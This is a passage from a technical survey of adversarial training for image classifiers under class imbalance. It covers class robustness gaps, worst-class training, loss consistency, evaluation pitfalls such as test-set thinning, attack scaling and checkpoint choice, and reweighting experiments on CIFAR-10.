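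Hu and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on two-class problems, with and without adversarial training, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the clean accuracy gap between the majority and minority classes at the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget they tried on each dataset. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing.

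| Data | $R=1$ | $R=2$ | $R=5$ | $R=10$ | Clean accuracy lost at $R=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Gaussian | 0 | 16 | 85 | 95 | 16 |
| MNIST | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| ImageNet | −1 | 4 | 31 | 45 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | −63 | 43 | 6 | 0 | 21 |

The first four rows fit the Gaussian theory. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy somewhat when the classes are equal, and it widens the gap more as the imbalance grows.

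The results differ on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary classifier already got every minority image wrong at $R=10$, so the gap could not grow. Hu and colleagues attribute this to heavy tails. By their measure, 52% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class were outliers, compared with 13% and 16% for the two MNIST classes. They also tried a deeper network, VGG-11, which raised the ordinary classifier's minority accuracy from 0% to 23%. They conclude that a weak model does not explain the result, but the 23-point improvement suggests that a weak model explains part of it.

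The −63 in the CIFAR-10 row comes from training on equal numbers of cats and dogs. Adversarial training still strongly favoured one class, which Hu and colleagues attribute to cats being harder to recognise.

### Giving up a whole class

With three or more classes, the classifier with the lowest balanced robust error may never predict one of them. Suppose three equally common classes have means of −2, 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move an input by 0.9. Thresholds at −1 and 1 are best without an attacker. Under attack, a single threshold at 0 has lower balanced robust error than those two thresholds, even though it assigns every input to one of the outer classes.

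| | Robust error, each outer class | Robust error, middle class | Balanced robust error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at −1 and 1 | 46.0% | 92.0% | 61.4% | 21.2% |
| One threshold at 0 | 13.6% | 100% | 42.4% | 34.9% |

Never predicting the middle class lowers balanced robust error by 19 percentage points. The middle region is 2 units wide, but the attacker can push out any input within 0.9 of either edge. Only inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 are safe, and they make up 8% of the middle class. The region also makes the outer classes easier to attack, because the attacker can push nearby inputs from those classes into it.

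Dobriban and colleagues analyse this choice for three Gaussian classes on a line, with any priors. If the region assigned to the middle class is narrower than twice the attack budget, an attacker can push any point out of it, so removing the region always lowers robust error. The best middle region is therefore either wider than that or absent, and a tiny change in the priors or the budget can switch the optimum between the two. They prove this for classifiers with two thresholds and for a broad family of more complicated ones, and conjecture that it holds for all classifiers.

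In the example, the switch comes at a budget of about 0.41. As the budget rises past this value, the middle class's robust error jumps from about 56% to 100%, while that of the outer classes falls from 28% to 6%. The jump does not occur with two classes or without an attacker.

At a budget of 0.9, giving the middle class extra weight does not produce a compromise. A single threshold at 0 remains best until the middle class has about 1.73 times the weight of each outer class. Above that weight, the best classifier assigns almost everything to the middle class, and the outer classes have a robust error above 99%.

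Without an attacker, abandoning a class does not lower the average error in this example. With an attacker, defending one class can add so much error on the others that abandoning it lowers the average error.

### Classes of unequal difficulty

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found large gaps between classes on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, which is balanced. They trained the same network with and without adversarial training, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and PGD. The error rates for two hard classes and two easy ones were:

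| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Clean error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Robust error, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Adversarial training raised the clean error by 23.5 percentage points on cats but only 4.3 points on cars. It also protected cats far less. The average robust error was 56.4%. The classes are the same size, so weights based on class size would all be equal and could not reduce the error on cats.

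Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two equally common Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other. They prove that the best robust linear classifier raises clean error on the spread-out class, where it is already higher, and lowers it on the compact class.

For example, let the spread-out class have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the compact class a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack budget of 1 moves the best single threshold from −0.34 to 0.24. This raises the clean error of the spread-out class from 12.1% to 18.9% and lowers that of the compact class from 4.9% to 1.3%. Under attack, the new threshold gives an error of 35.2% for the spread-out class and 10.8% for the compact class.

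Weights can help here if they reflect difficulty instead of frequency. Counting the spread-out class twice moves the threshold to −1/3, where both classes have a robust error of 25.2%. The average rises from 23.0% to 25.2%.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found gaps in accuracy between classes on six image datasets with many kinds of network. The same classes tended to be difficult whatever the network or optimiser. On CIFAR-10, the patterns of accuracy across classes had a cosine similarity above 0.93 for every pair of architectures, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This suggests that the images themselves are the main cause. For example, cats and dogs look alike, and networks often confuse them.

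Benz and colleagues tried to close the gaps by changing the class weights during training. After each pass through the data, they added 0.05 to the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and subtracted 0.05 from the others. In ordinary training, this moved the worst class from 9 points below average to less than 3 points below, while overall accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 91.1%.

The tradeoff was much worse under attack. Robust accuracy on cats, the most vulnerable class, went from more than 30 points below average to about 15 below, but average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. Cats gained only about 7 points, so roughly half of the narrowing came from lower robustness on other classes.

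Fixed class weights had little effect until they became extreme. In ordinary training, weighting cat images ten times as heavily raised accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 84.1%. Weighting them 100 times as heavily raised it to 97.0% but cut overall accuracy to 60.9%. Moderate weights should have little effect on a network that can fit nearly all its training images.

Xu and colleagues split each class's robust error into its clean error and its boundary risk (the extra errors that the attacker causes). They found that changing a class's attack budget worked better than reweighting its boundary risk. Raising the weight on the boundary risk of the deer class lowered that risk but raised the clean error, so robust error on deer improved little. Training with a larger attack budget for deer lowered the boundary risk without raising the clean error.

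Applying both tools to all classes, according to how far each class fell short, reduced the highest robust error of any class from 82.7% to 69.5%. Average robust error also fell, from 56.4% to 52.7%, but average clean error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

### Training for the worst class

A more direct remedy is to change the objective. Instead of the average of the class robust errors $r_c$, the developer can minimise the largest of them:

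$$\min_\theta\;\max_{c}\; r_c(\theta).$$

Under this objective a classifier cannot give up a class, because that class would then have an error of 100%.

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, propose worst-class adversarial training based on this idea. Their method treats training as a repeated game in which one player chooses the network and the other chooses the class weights. At the start of each round, the weight of class $c$ is proportional to

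$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{i<t}L^{\text{val}}_c(f^{\,i})\Big),$$

where $L^{\text{val}}_c(f^{\,i})$ is the loss on held-out images of class $c$ in round $i$, and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Classes with persistently high losses gain weight. The average over all classes also takes part as if it were an extra class, which limits how far training can neglect it. At the end, the developer keeps the version of the network whose worst class had the lowest held-out loss.

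Li and Liu compared WAT with the methods of Xu et al. and Benz et al., and with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the attack used 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Under PGD, average | Under PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
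| TRADES | 82.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, weights | 81.8% | 69.2% | 49.0% | 30.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, weights and budgets | 80.7% | 71.4% | 49.2% | 32.0% |
| Benz and colleagues, weights | 76.3% | 67.1% | 43.3% | 33.8% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 69.5% | 49.1% | 36.6% |

WAT improved the worst class by 11.4 points over TRADES but lost 2.6 points of average robust accuracy. The weights of Benz and colleagues improved the worst class by less and lost more than three times as much average robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the worst-class accuracy of the first four methods was another 3.5 to 5.9 points lower.

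Finding good weights by hand is difficult. When Li and Liu raised the hardest class's share of the total weight from 0.05 to 0.15, its robust accuracy rose by 23.1% and the average hardly changed. Much of that gain may have come from correcting a starting weight that was too low, since an equal share among ten classes is 0.10. Raising the share again to 0.25 lowered both worst-class and average robust accuracy.

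Protecting the worst class can raise the average error far more than it did in these experiments. In the example with three classes and a budget of 0.9, thresholds of about −1.4 and 1.4 minimize the worst-class error. Every class then has a robust error of about 62%, whereas giving up the middle class results in an average of 42%. No fixed set of class weights makes the thresholds that minimize worst-class error globally optimal. Gradient descent could still find them, because they are a local optimum for suitable weights, but it could just as well converge to a solution that gives up a class.

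Worst-class training is also harder to apply to long-tailed data. Li and Liu's bound on the gap between training and test error assumes equal class sizes, and their method needs held-out images to estimate the loss on each class. A tail class with 100 images can spare few of them, so its estimated loss, and therefore its weight, would be noisy.

### Losses that can mislead training

Adversarial training minimises a smoother loss in place of whichever objective the developer chooses. Without an attacker, cross-entropy is consistent, so bringing the loss close enough to its minimum guarantees that the error is close to its own minimum. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) shows that under attack this guarantee can fail for every convex loss, including cross-entropy.

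For example, suppose all inputs lie between $-\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$, and each label is a fair coin flip. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which any constant classifier achieves. The lowest possible cross-entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.6931, which the network reaches by giving every input a score of zero.

Suppose the score is instead 0.001 for inputs above zero and −0.001 for the rest. The attacker can move any input to either side, so the robust error is 100%, yet the loss under attack is 0.6936, almost the minimum. Shrinking the scores toward zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the robust error stays at 100%. Without an attacker, these tiny scores would not increase the error, because every classifier is wrong half the time when the labels are coin flips.

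Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give an exact condition for two classes. A loss $\ell$ is consistent under attack for every distribution only if some score $s$ satisfies

$$\frac{\ell(s)+\ell(-s)}{2}<\ell(0).$$

The loss must therefore be lower on average when a network commits to an answer than when its score is 0, even if both classes are equally likely. No convex loss meets this condition, but the ramp loss does. It falls in a straight line from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of 1 and is flat elsewhere. The flat parts have no gradient, which makes the ramp loss harder to train with.

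Convex losses that fail under attack for some distributions can still be consistent for others. Frank (2024) proved that, for distributions with a density, they are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. In 2025, Frank bounded how quickly robust error must fall as the loss approaches its minimum. Dobriban and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers and two equally common Gaussian classes, minimising a strictly decreasing convex loss under attack gives the best robust weights.

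Balancing the classes can create ties between classifiers, which make the robust error sensitive to small fluctuations in the score. For example, if two Gaussian classes are centered at $\pm\mu$, an attacker with a budget of exactly $\mu$ can make them indistinguishable. With a 4:1 negative majority, the unique best classifier always answers "negative". The optimal score is −1.39 everywhere, so small fluctuations around it change no answers. With equal class weights, always answering "positive" is just as good. The optimal score is then zero everywhere, and tiny fluctuations can raise the robust error from 50% to 100%.

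No published theorem appears to cover whether class-weighted or logit-adjusted losses are consistent for balanced robust error. For two classes, the results above extend directly to full class weighting, because this weighting is equivalent on average to drawing both classes equally often.

Logit adjustment needs a different argument. With an unrestricted model, adding the log priors inside the loss is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training followed by a shift of the threshold. Let $\pi$ be the prior of the positive class, and let $r_+(t)$ and $r_-(t)$ be the two classes' robust errors when the classifier answers "positive" for scores above $t$. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, cross-entropy under attack equals

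$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[\pi\,\sigma(-t)\,r_+(t)+(1-\pi)\,\sigma(t)\,r_-(t)\big]\,dt .$$

The loss thus sums robust errors over every threshold, with different class weights at each. At the threshold logit adjustment uses, $t=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, both weights are $\pi(1-\pi)$. A single score function can be optimal at all thresholds because the best "positive" regions for different thresholds can be nested. Logit adjustment therefore gives an ideal two-class model the lowest balanced robust error, unless classifiers tie for best at equal weights.

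This argument depends on having one score and one threshold, so it does not carry over to three or more classes. It also assumes an unrestricted model.

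## Measuring balanced error under attack

Published robustness figures for the same method can be tens of percentage points apart. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) proposed AT-BSL, adversarial training with the balanced softmax loss. Wang and colleagues later used AT-BSL as a baseline for their own method, TAET, and Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) also used it as a baseline in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*. All three teams tested AT-BSL with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, using AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

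| Experiment | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, average over classes | 18.29% |
| Yue and colleagues | 28.01% |
| Wang and colleagues, share of all test images | 45.78% |
| Xian and colleagues | 52.30% |

Before comparing such numbers, a reader has to check the test set, the attack, the checkpoint (the saved version of the network that the researchers tested) and the number of test images in the rare classes.

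### Balanced and long-tailed test sets

Plain and balanced accuracy are equal on a balanced test set but can differ widely on a long-tailed one, so the table lists two figures for Wang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues appear to have thinned the test set as well as the training set, judging by their results for individual classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. Thinning them to a ratio of 10, in the same way as the training images, would leave 278 dogs, 215 frogs, 166 horses, 129 ships and 100 trucks. AT-BSL's clean accuracy on dogs was 58.63%, which is 163 out of 278, and every figure for trucks is a whole percentage, as expected with 100 images.

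The next table gives their AutoAttack results for AT-BSL. The last column is the plain accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the largest class, assuming the test set had the same class ratio as the training set in each case.

| Imbalance ratio | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Plain accuracy of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.3% | 35.0% | 24% |
| 20 | 21.5% | 36.4% | 29% |
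| 50 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 36% |
| 100 | 18.3% | 45.8% | 40% |

As the imbalance grows, plain accuracy rises and balanced accuracy falls. At a ratio of 100, plain accuracy is only about five points higher than that of a classifier that always predicts the same class, and no attack can change that classifier's predictions. Wang and colleagues were right to want a different measure for this test set, and their "balanced robustness" is a sensible choice.

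Balanced robustness is less of a departure from earlier work than its proponents suggest. The earlier papers seem to have used balanced test sets, on which ordinary accuracy under attack is the same as balanced robustness. Wu and colleagues followed the procedure of Cui and colleagues, who thinned only the training images. Their AutoAttack accuracy for standard adversarial training fell from 35.51% at an imbalance ratio of 10 to 25.97% at 100, as one would expect on a balanced test set. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, AT-BSL's accuracy fell similarly, from 39.12% to 28.01%. Cho and colleagues report accuracies for the rarest CIFAR-10-LT class to one decimal place, which is consistent with testing on all 1,000 of its test images.

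Xian and colleagues adopt the new measure and report both plain and balanced accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-100. AT-BSL scored 31.20% plain accuracy and 22.80% balanced accuracy, so their test set cannot have been balanced. Their 52.30% on CIFAR-10-LT is probably also plain accuracy, and the comparable figure is 45.78%.

The meaning of "tail" also needs checking because it varies between papers. On CIFAR-10-LT, it means only the rarest class in Cho and colleagues' tables, the five rarest classes in Wang and colleagues', and the eight rarest of the ten classes in Zhang and colleagues'.

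### How rescaled scores weaken PGD

When an attack fails for technical reasons, the classifier looks more robust than it is. Some corrections for class imbalance make PGD fail in this way. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, and Wu and colleagues examine that gradient at the network's last layer. Let $f$ be the features that enter this layer, $W_c$ the weight vector of class $c$, $p_c$ the predicted probability and $y$ the true class. Then

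$$\nabla_f L=\sum_{c\neq y}p_c\,(W_c-W_y).$$

Each term pushes the features away from the true class and towards class $c$. Classes with a higher probability get more weight, so PGD concentrates on the wrong classes that are easiest to reach. This works only if the model gives nearby wrong classes higher probabilities than distant ones.

Suppose the true class has a score of 2, a close rival 1.5 and a distant rival −1. Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number leaves the decision unchanged but alters the probabilities:

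| Scores multiplied by | Close rival | Distant rival | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33.4% | 33.3% | equally towards both |
| 1 | 36.6% | 3.0% | mainly towards the close rival |
| 1,000 | 0 after rounding | 0 after rounding | none |

Wu and colleagues tested this by dividing all the last-layer weights of a trained network by the same constant. The rescaling did not change clean accuracy or AutoAttack accuracy. PGD accuracy was lowest near the original scale and rose as the weights became larger or smaller.

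With very large scores, the gradient vanished on the images that the network classified correctly, as in Croce and Hein's analysis. With very small scores, the push became the average of all the weight vectors minus the weight vector of the true class. This push was the same for every image of a class and at every step, so PGD lost most of the benefit of taking many steps.

Classifier re-scaling, a correction for imbalance that developers apply after training, shrinks every score as a side effect. It divides each class's weight vector by the class size raised to a power, 0.3 in this experiment. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the divisor is about 13 for the largest class and 4 for the smallest, so the tail classes gain relative to the head classes.

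| | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| With classifier re-scaling | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% |

Re-scaling seems to add almost ten points of robust accuracy under PGD, but it adds only 0.08 points under AutoAttack. The improvement on clean images is real, since no attack is involved. $\tau$-normalisation, which divides each weight vector by a power of its own length, produced a smaller false gain, with 36.57% robust accuracy under PGD and 29.77% under AutoAttack.

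A developer can easily test for this problem by multiplying all the adjusted scores by a common constant and running PGD again at several scales. Scaling doesn't change the classifier's decisions, so any drop in accuracy shows a weakness in the first attack. AutoAttack largely avoids the problem because its loss doesn't depend on scale. Wu and colleagues ran only two of its four attacks because they found that the other two added few successes, so their AutoAttack accuracy figures may be slightly too high.

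Changing the last layer before training can have a similar effect. Yue and colleagues trained AT-BSL with a cosine classifier, which scores each class by the angle between its weight vector and the features. PGD accuracy rose from 31.91% to 34.73%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 29.48% to 28.43%. They attribute the difference to smaller gradients. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient should not weaken the attack unless it rounds to zero. The averaging that Wu and colleagues describe may be the better explanation, because cosine scores lie in a narrow range.

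### Attacking the adjusted classifier

If a developer adjusts the thresholds after training, the attack must target the adjusted classifier. Perturbations computed against the original network can push an image towards a class other than the one the adjusted classifier would most easily mistake it for.

In an invented example with an imbalance ratio of 50, the network scores a truck 2.0 for "truck", 1.5 for "airplane" and 0.5 for "ship". The attacker can cut the lead of "truck" over any one rival by 2 points. Against the original network, the easiest target is "airplane", where the lead is only 0.5. Logit adjustment after training widens that lead to 4.4, because airplanes are 50 times as common as trucks. Ships are only about 1.5 times as common as trucks, so the lead over "ship" grows only from 1.5 to 1.9.

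The old perturbation, aimed at "airplane", now fails, so a careless test that relied on it would count the truck as robust. But a new attack on the adjusted classifier, aimed at "ship", would succeed.

### When accuracy under CW is lower than under AutoAttack

A model's accuracy under any attack within the budget is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, so when two attacks give different results for the same model and test set, the lower accuracy is the better estimate. For example, in Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-100-LT experiment, a defence called MMA had an accuracy of 14.54% under AutoAttack but 12.35% under the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, so its robust accuracy there is at most 12.35%.

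Wang and colleagues report that training with larger PGD steps raised TAET's accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.17% to 37.74%. The same model's accuracy under PGD was 36.20%, so 37.74% overstates its robust accuracy if both attacks used the same images and budget.

The CW results in the main TAET comparison are harder to interpret. At a ratio of 10, six of the eleven methods have lower balanced accuracy under CW than under AutoAttack, most by 10 points or more, while the other five have higher balanced accuracy under CW. ADT, in the table below, is another form of adversarial training.

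| Method | PGD, 20 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADT | 26.00% | 10.05% | 25.06% |
| AT-BSL | 26.86% | 15.67% | 25.26% |
| TAET | 35.15% | 57.59% | 30.57% |

This is probably because CW used a different perturbation budget. The paper's experimental settings list CW among the attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, but its appendix defines CW as a search for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that causes an error, with no $\ell_\infty$ limit. If the experiments followed the appendix, CW could make changes that AutoAttack could not, which would explain the low accuracies.

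If CW ran with no limit on the size of the perturbation, the high accuracies under it would mean that its search often failed. An attacker with no limit can turn a photograph of a truck into one of a ship, so a perfect search would fool any classifier that doesn't give every image the same label. TAET's lead over AT-BSL is 42 points under CW and 5 points under AutoAttack, and only the AutoAttack lead is usable evidence of robustness at 8/255.

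Yue and colleagues also ran CW, but in 20 steps within the 8/255 budget, so the "CW" columns in these two papers measure different things. As is usual, AT-BSL's accuracy at a ratio of 10 was lower under AutoAttack (39.12%) than under CW (40.77%).

### Best and last checkpoints

Adversarially trained networks often suffer from robust overfitting: late in training they keep improving on the training images while their robust error on test images rises. Researchers therefore report the last checkpoint, the one with the highest PGD accuracy, or both. Cho and colleagues give both for CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50:

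| Method | Rarest class under PGD, best | Rarest class under PGD, last | All classes under AutoAttack, best | All classes under AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-BSL | 22.0% | 8.7% | 32.27% | 27.46% |
| RoBal | 33.1% | 15.9% | 28.83% | 25.00% |
| Cho and colleagues | 36.9% | 36.2% | 34.32% | 33.74% |

Wu and colleagues proposed RoBal in 2021. AT-BSL loses 13 points on the rarest class between its best and last checkpoints but only 5 points overall, though the two losses were measured under different attacks.

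The choice of checkpoint also changes the size of the measured improvement. Cho and colleagues highlight a gain of 20.3 points over RoBal on the rarest class, which compares the last checkpoint of each method. Between the best checkpoints, the gain is 3.8 points. The true gain may be larger, because RoBal uses a cosine classifier, which probably inflates its PGD accuracy.

The checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy can be worse than the last one on more important measures. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 50, AT-BSL's best checkpoint by PGD accuracy had an AutoAttack accuracy of 10.91%, against 11.21% for its last. Its clean accuracy on the ten rarest classes was 10.3%, against 17.8% for the last. Choosing a checkpoint on the test images also makes the result look better than it would on new data. Xian and colleagues choose on validation images instead, but long-tailed data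 has few of these for the rare classes, where they are most needed.

Even results reported only from the last checkpoint may reflect early stopping. Wu and colleagues state that they trained for 80 epochs, divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 60 and 75, and tested the last checkpoint. Yue and colleagues ran the published RoBal code and were surprised to see no robust overfitting. They found that the code divided the learning rate by 10 at *every* epoch after the 60th and by 100 at every epoch after the 75th. By epoch 80 the rate was $10^{-26}$, so the network had effectively stopped learning soon after epoch 60. When they corrected the schedule, PGD accuracy declined after the first reduction in the learning rate, as it usually does on CIFAR-10.

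This probably explains why Wu and colleagues' last checkpoints score about as well as other teams' best ones. Their standard adversarial training scored 28.15% under AutoAttack. With the same architecture and imbalance ratio, Yue and colleagues got 27.07% at the best checkpoint and 24.94% at the last.

Checkpoints explain only part of the gap between Wang and colleagues' results and the other teams'. A balanced average over a thinned test set estimates the same quantity as accuracy on a balanced one, so the results for AT-BSL should agree. At a ratio of 50, AT-BSL's last checkpoint scored 26.97% in Yue and colleagues' experiments and 27.46% in Cho and colleagues', but 19.79% in Wang and colleagues'. TAET scored 25.3%, below what the other two teams got from AT-BSL. Whatever lowered AT-BSL's result may have lowered TAET's too, so the comparison within Wang and colleagues' paper could still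 be fair. But it doesn't show that TAET beats AT-BSL as other researchers have trained it.

### Sampling error in rare classes

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Under PGD at a ratio of 10, TAET correctly classified 27% of about 100 truck test images and AT-BSL 19%, with standard errors of 4.4 and 3.9 points. If the two errors were independent, the 8-point gain would have a standard error of 5.9 points and a 95% interval from about −4 to 20. The gain is therefore weak evidence that TAET is better on trucks. The gain on ships, about 15 points on 129 images, is more convincing because it is 2.6 standard errors.

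Both networks were tested on the same truck images, so their errors are not independent, and a paired comparison could show whether the difference between them is more than chance. Suppose TAET correctly classified all 19 trucks that AT-BSL did, plus eight more. If the methods were equally good, all eight disagreements would favour the same method less than 1% of the time. If instead the networks never classified the same truck correctly, they would disagree on 46 images, with TAET correct on 27 and AT-BSL on 19, a split that could easily be chance. Publishing the results for each image would let readers make this comparison.

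Balanced accuracy inherits the noise of the rare classes because it gives them full weight. With $n_c$ test images and accuracy $p_c$ in class $c$, its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}.$$

With ten classes at 30% accuracy each, balanced accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set, 0.9 points when the test set is thinned to an imbalance ratio of 10, and 2.3 points at a ratio of 100, where the rarest class has ten images. Under AutoAttack, TAET's balanced accuracy is 5.3 points higher than AT-BSL's at a ratio of 10 and 4.7 points higher at 100. Treating the two methods' results as independent, the lead at 10 is about four times its standard error, but the lead at 100 is less than twice its standard error and could be partly or wholly due to chance.

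Xian and colleagues report the spread of results over three random seeds, and Zhang and colleagues report it over three random long-tailed training sets. These spreads measure how much the result depends on training. If every run uses the same test images, the spreads do not include the error that comes from having only a few test images of rare classes.

For CIFAR the remedy is simple because the full balanced test set already exists, but real-world datasets often have no more rare images to add. The skin-lesion data that Wang and colleagues use have 10,015 images in seven classes and an imbalance ratio of about 59, so the rarest class can have at most about 155 images. If a fifth of those are used for testing, classifying one of them differently changes balanced accuracy by about half a point. TAET leads AT-BSL by 0.7 points on these data under AutoAttack.

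## Experiments: reweighting and threshold adjustment inside adversarial training

The basic experiments on correcting for imbalance inside adversarial training date from 2021 to 2024. Newer methods have beaten their best results but change several other things at once, so the older experiments are still the most direct tests of reweighting and threshold adjustment. On CIFAR-10-LT, logit adjustment raised clean accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2 to 6.

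### Adversarial training without a correction

In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021; not the team that proposed TAET) kept all 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in each of five head classes and only 50 in each of five tail classes. After ordinary training, a ResNet-18's average clean accuracy was about twice as high on the head classes as on the tail classes. After adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, it was 16 times as high. The ordinary network classified about 40% of frogs and 60% of trucks correctly. The adversarially trained network scored 0% on both of those classes and on a third tail class.

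The ratio of 16 is unstable because its denominator is close to zero. In the same paper's main experiments, with the same class sizes, adversarial training gave an average clean accuracy of 85.6% on head classes and 9.0% on tail classes, a ratio of 9.5, which is still far worse than 2. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning* (2023) found the same pattern in a toy problem with two classes: imbalance moved the boundary deep into the minority class under adversarial training but did little damage under ordinary training.

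The earlier result of Cho and colleagues at a budget of 2/255 is consistent with this, since ordinary training was more robust than adversarial training on tail classes. At the usual 8/255, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy on the rarest class of 12.7% on clean images and 1.0% under PGD. AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.57% to 30.35%, but accuracy on the rarest class fell to 5.3% on clean images and 0.2% under PGD.

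### Class weights on horses and cats

Wang and colleagues then tried class weights on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In one experiment, the training set had 5,000 cats and 50 horses, and the weight on each horse ranged from 1 to 200 times the weight on each cat. In ordinary training, larger weights raised accuracy on horses and only slightly lowered it on cats. In adversarial training, the two classes traded places:

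| Weight on horses | Horses, clean | Cats, clean | Horses, under attack | Cats, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 150 | about 60% | about 60% | about 50% | about 50% |

At a weight of 200, the network was less robust on cats than on horses. Three other pairs of classes behaved similarly.

Balanced accuracy under attack is 50% in both rows, which is what a constant classifier achieves. Balanced clean accuracy rises only from 50% to 60%. The weights therefore changed which class the network got wrong but hardly improved its ability to distinguish horses from cats. Fifty horses may be too few to learn robust features from.

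### Poor separation and sensitivity to weights

Weights matter much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where their effect fades. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarially trained networks separate the classes poorly. Their two-dimensional plots of the last-layer features show the classes well apart after ordinary training and mixed together after adversarial training. Weights lose their effect once a network fits its training data perfectly, which a network under attack may never do.

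The earlier toy example shows how an attack can prevent a perfect fit, and is an extreme version of what happened to the horses and cats. It had 99 common examples at position 0 and one rare example at position 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can move both classes to the same point, so no boundary classifies both correctly. The best classifier then always predicts "common" if the rare example's weight is below 99 and always predicts "rare" if the weight is above 99.

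Wang and colleagues support their account with a Gaussian model almost identical to the one in which Cho and colleagues derived the tail class's errors. Each of $d$ coordinates has variance $\sigma^2$, with mean $\eta$ in the head class and $-\eta$ in the tail class. The head class is $K$ times as common, and each tail example has weight $\rho$. The best classifier answers "head" if the coordinates add up to more than

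$$b=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}\,\ln\frac{\rho}{K}.$$

The published lemma has an extra factor of $d$ because its proof takes the standard deviation of the sum to be $d\sigma$ instead of $\sqrt d\,\sigma$.

The argument survives the correction. Let $a=\sqrt d\,\eta/\sigma$ be the distance from each class mean to the midpoint, in standard deviations. Without weights, the tail class's error is $\Phi(-a+\ln K/2a)$ and the head class's is $\Phi(-a-\ln K/2a)$. With full weights ($\rho=K$), both are $\Phi(-a)$. At an imbalance ratio of 100, this gives:

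| Distance $a$ | Tail error, no weights | Head error, no weights | Error in each class, full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 90.4% | 0.05% | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 40.1% |

Full weights barely reduce accuracy on the head class when the classes are far apart, but reduce it a lot when they are close together. The results in the last row are close to the clean results for horses and cats.

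Wang and colleagues conclude that reweighting may stop being useful under adversarial training. The model supports only the weaker claim that reweighting raises head-class error more when the classes are poorly separated. Full weights still minimise balanced error at every distance, and at $a=1$ they reduce it from 45.2% to 15.9%.

### Class weights with ten classes

The paper's experiments with all ten classes support weighting more than its conclusion does. They used the class-balanced weights of Cui and colleagues, which are close to inverse class frequency. In the "step" datasets below, five classes keep all their images and the other five are reduced equally. In the "exponential" datasets, class sizes decrease as they do in CIFAR-10-LT. Each cell gives accuracy on a balanced test set, first without weights and then with them. The tail is the five smallest classes.

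| Training set | Clean, all | Clean, tail | PGD, all | PGD, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, ratio 10 | 63.3% → 73.3% | 40.6% → 74.8% | 37.0% → 41.3% | 14.2% → 42.2% |
| Exponential, ratio 10 | 72.0% → 75.2% | 64.1% → 76.9% | 37.9% → 41.0% | 26.8% → 41.7% |
| Exponential, ratio 100 | 48.4% → 57.5% | 23.0% → 56.5% | 26.9% → 29.0% | 6.2% → 26.5% |
| Step, ratio 100 | 47.3% → 37.7% | 9.0% → 19.6% | 30.4% → 25.6% | 1.6% → 10.3% |

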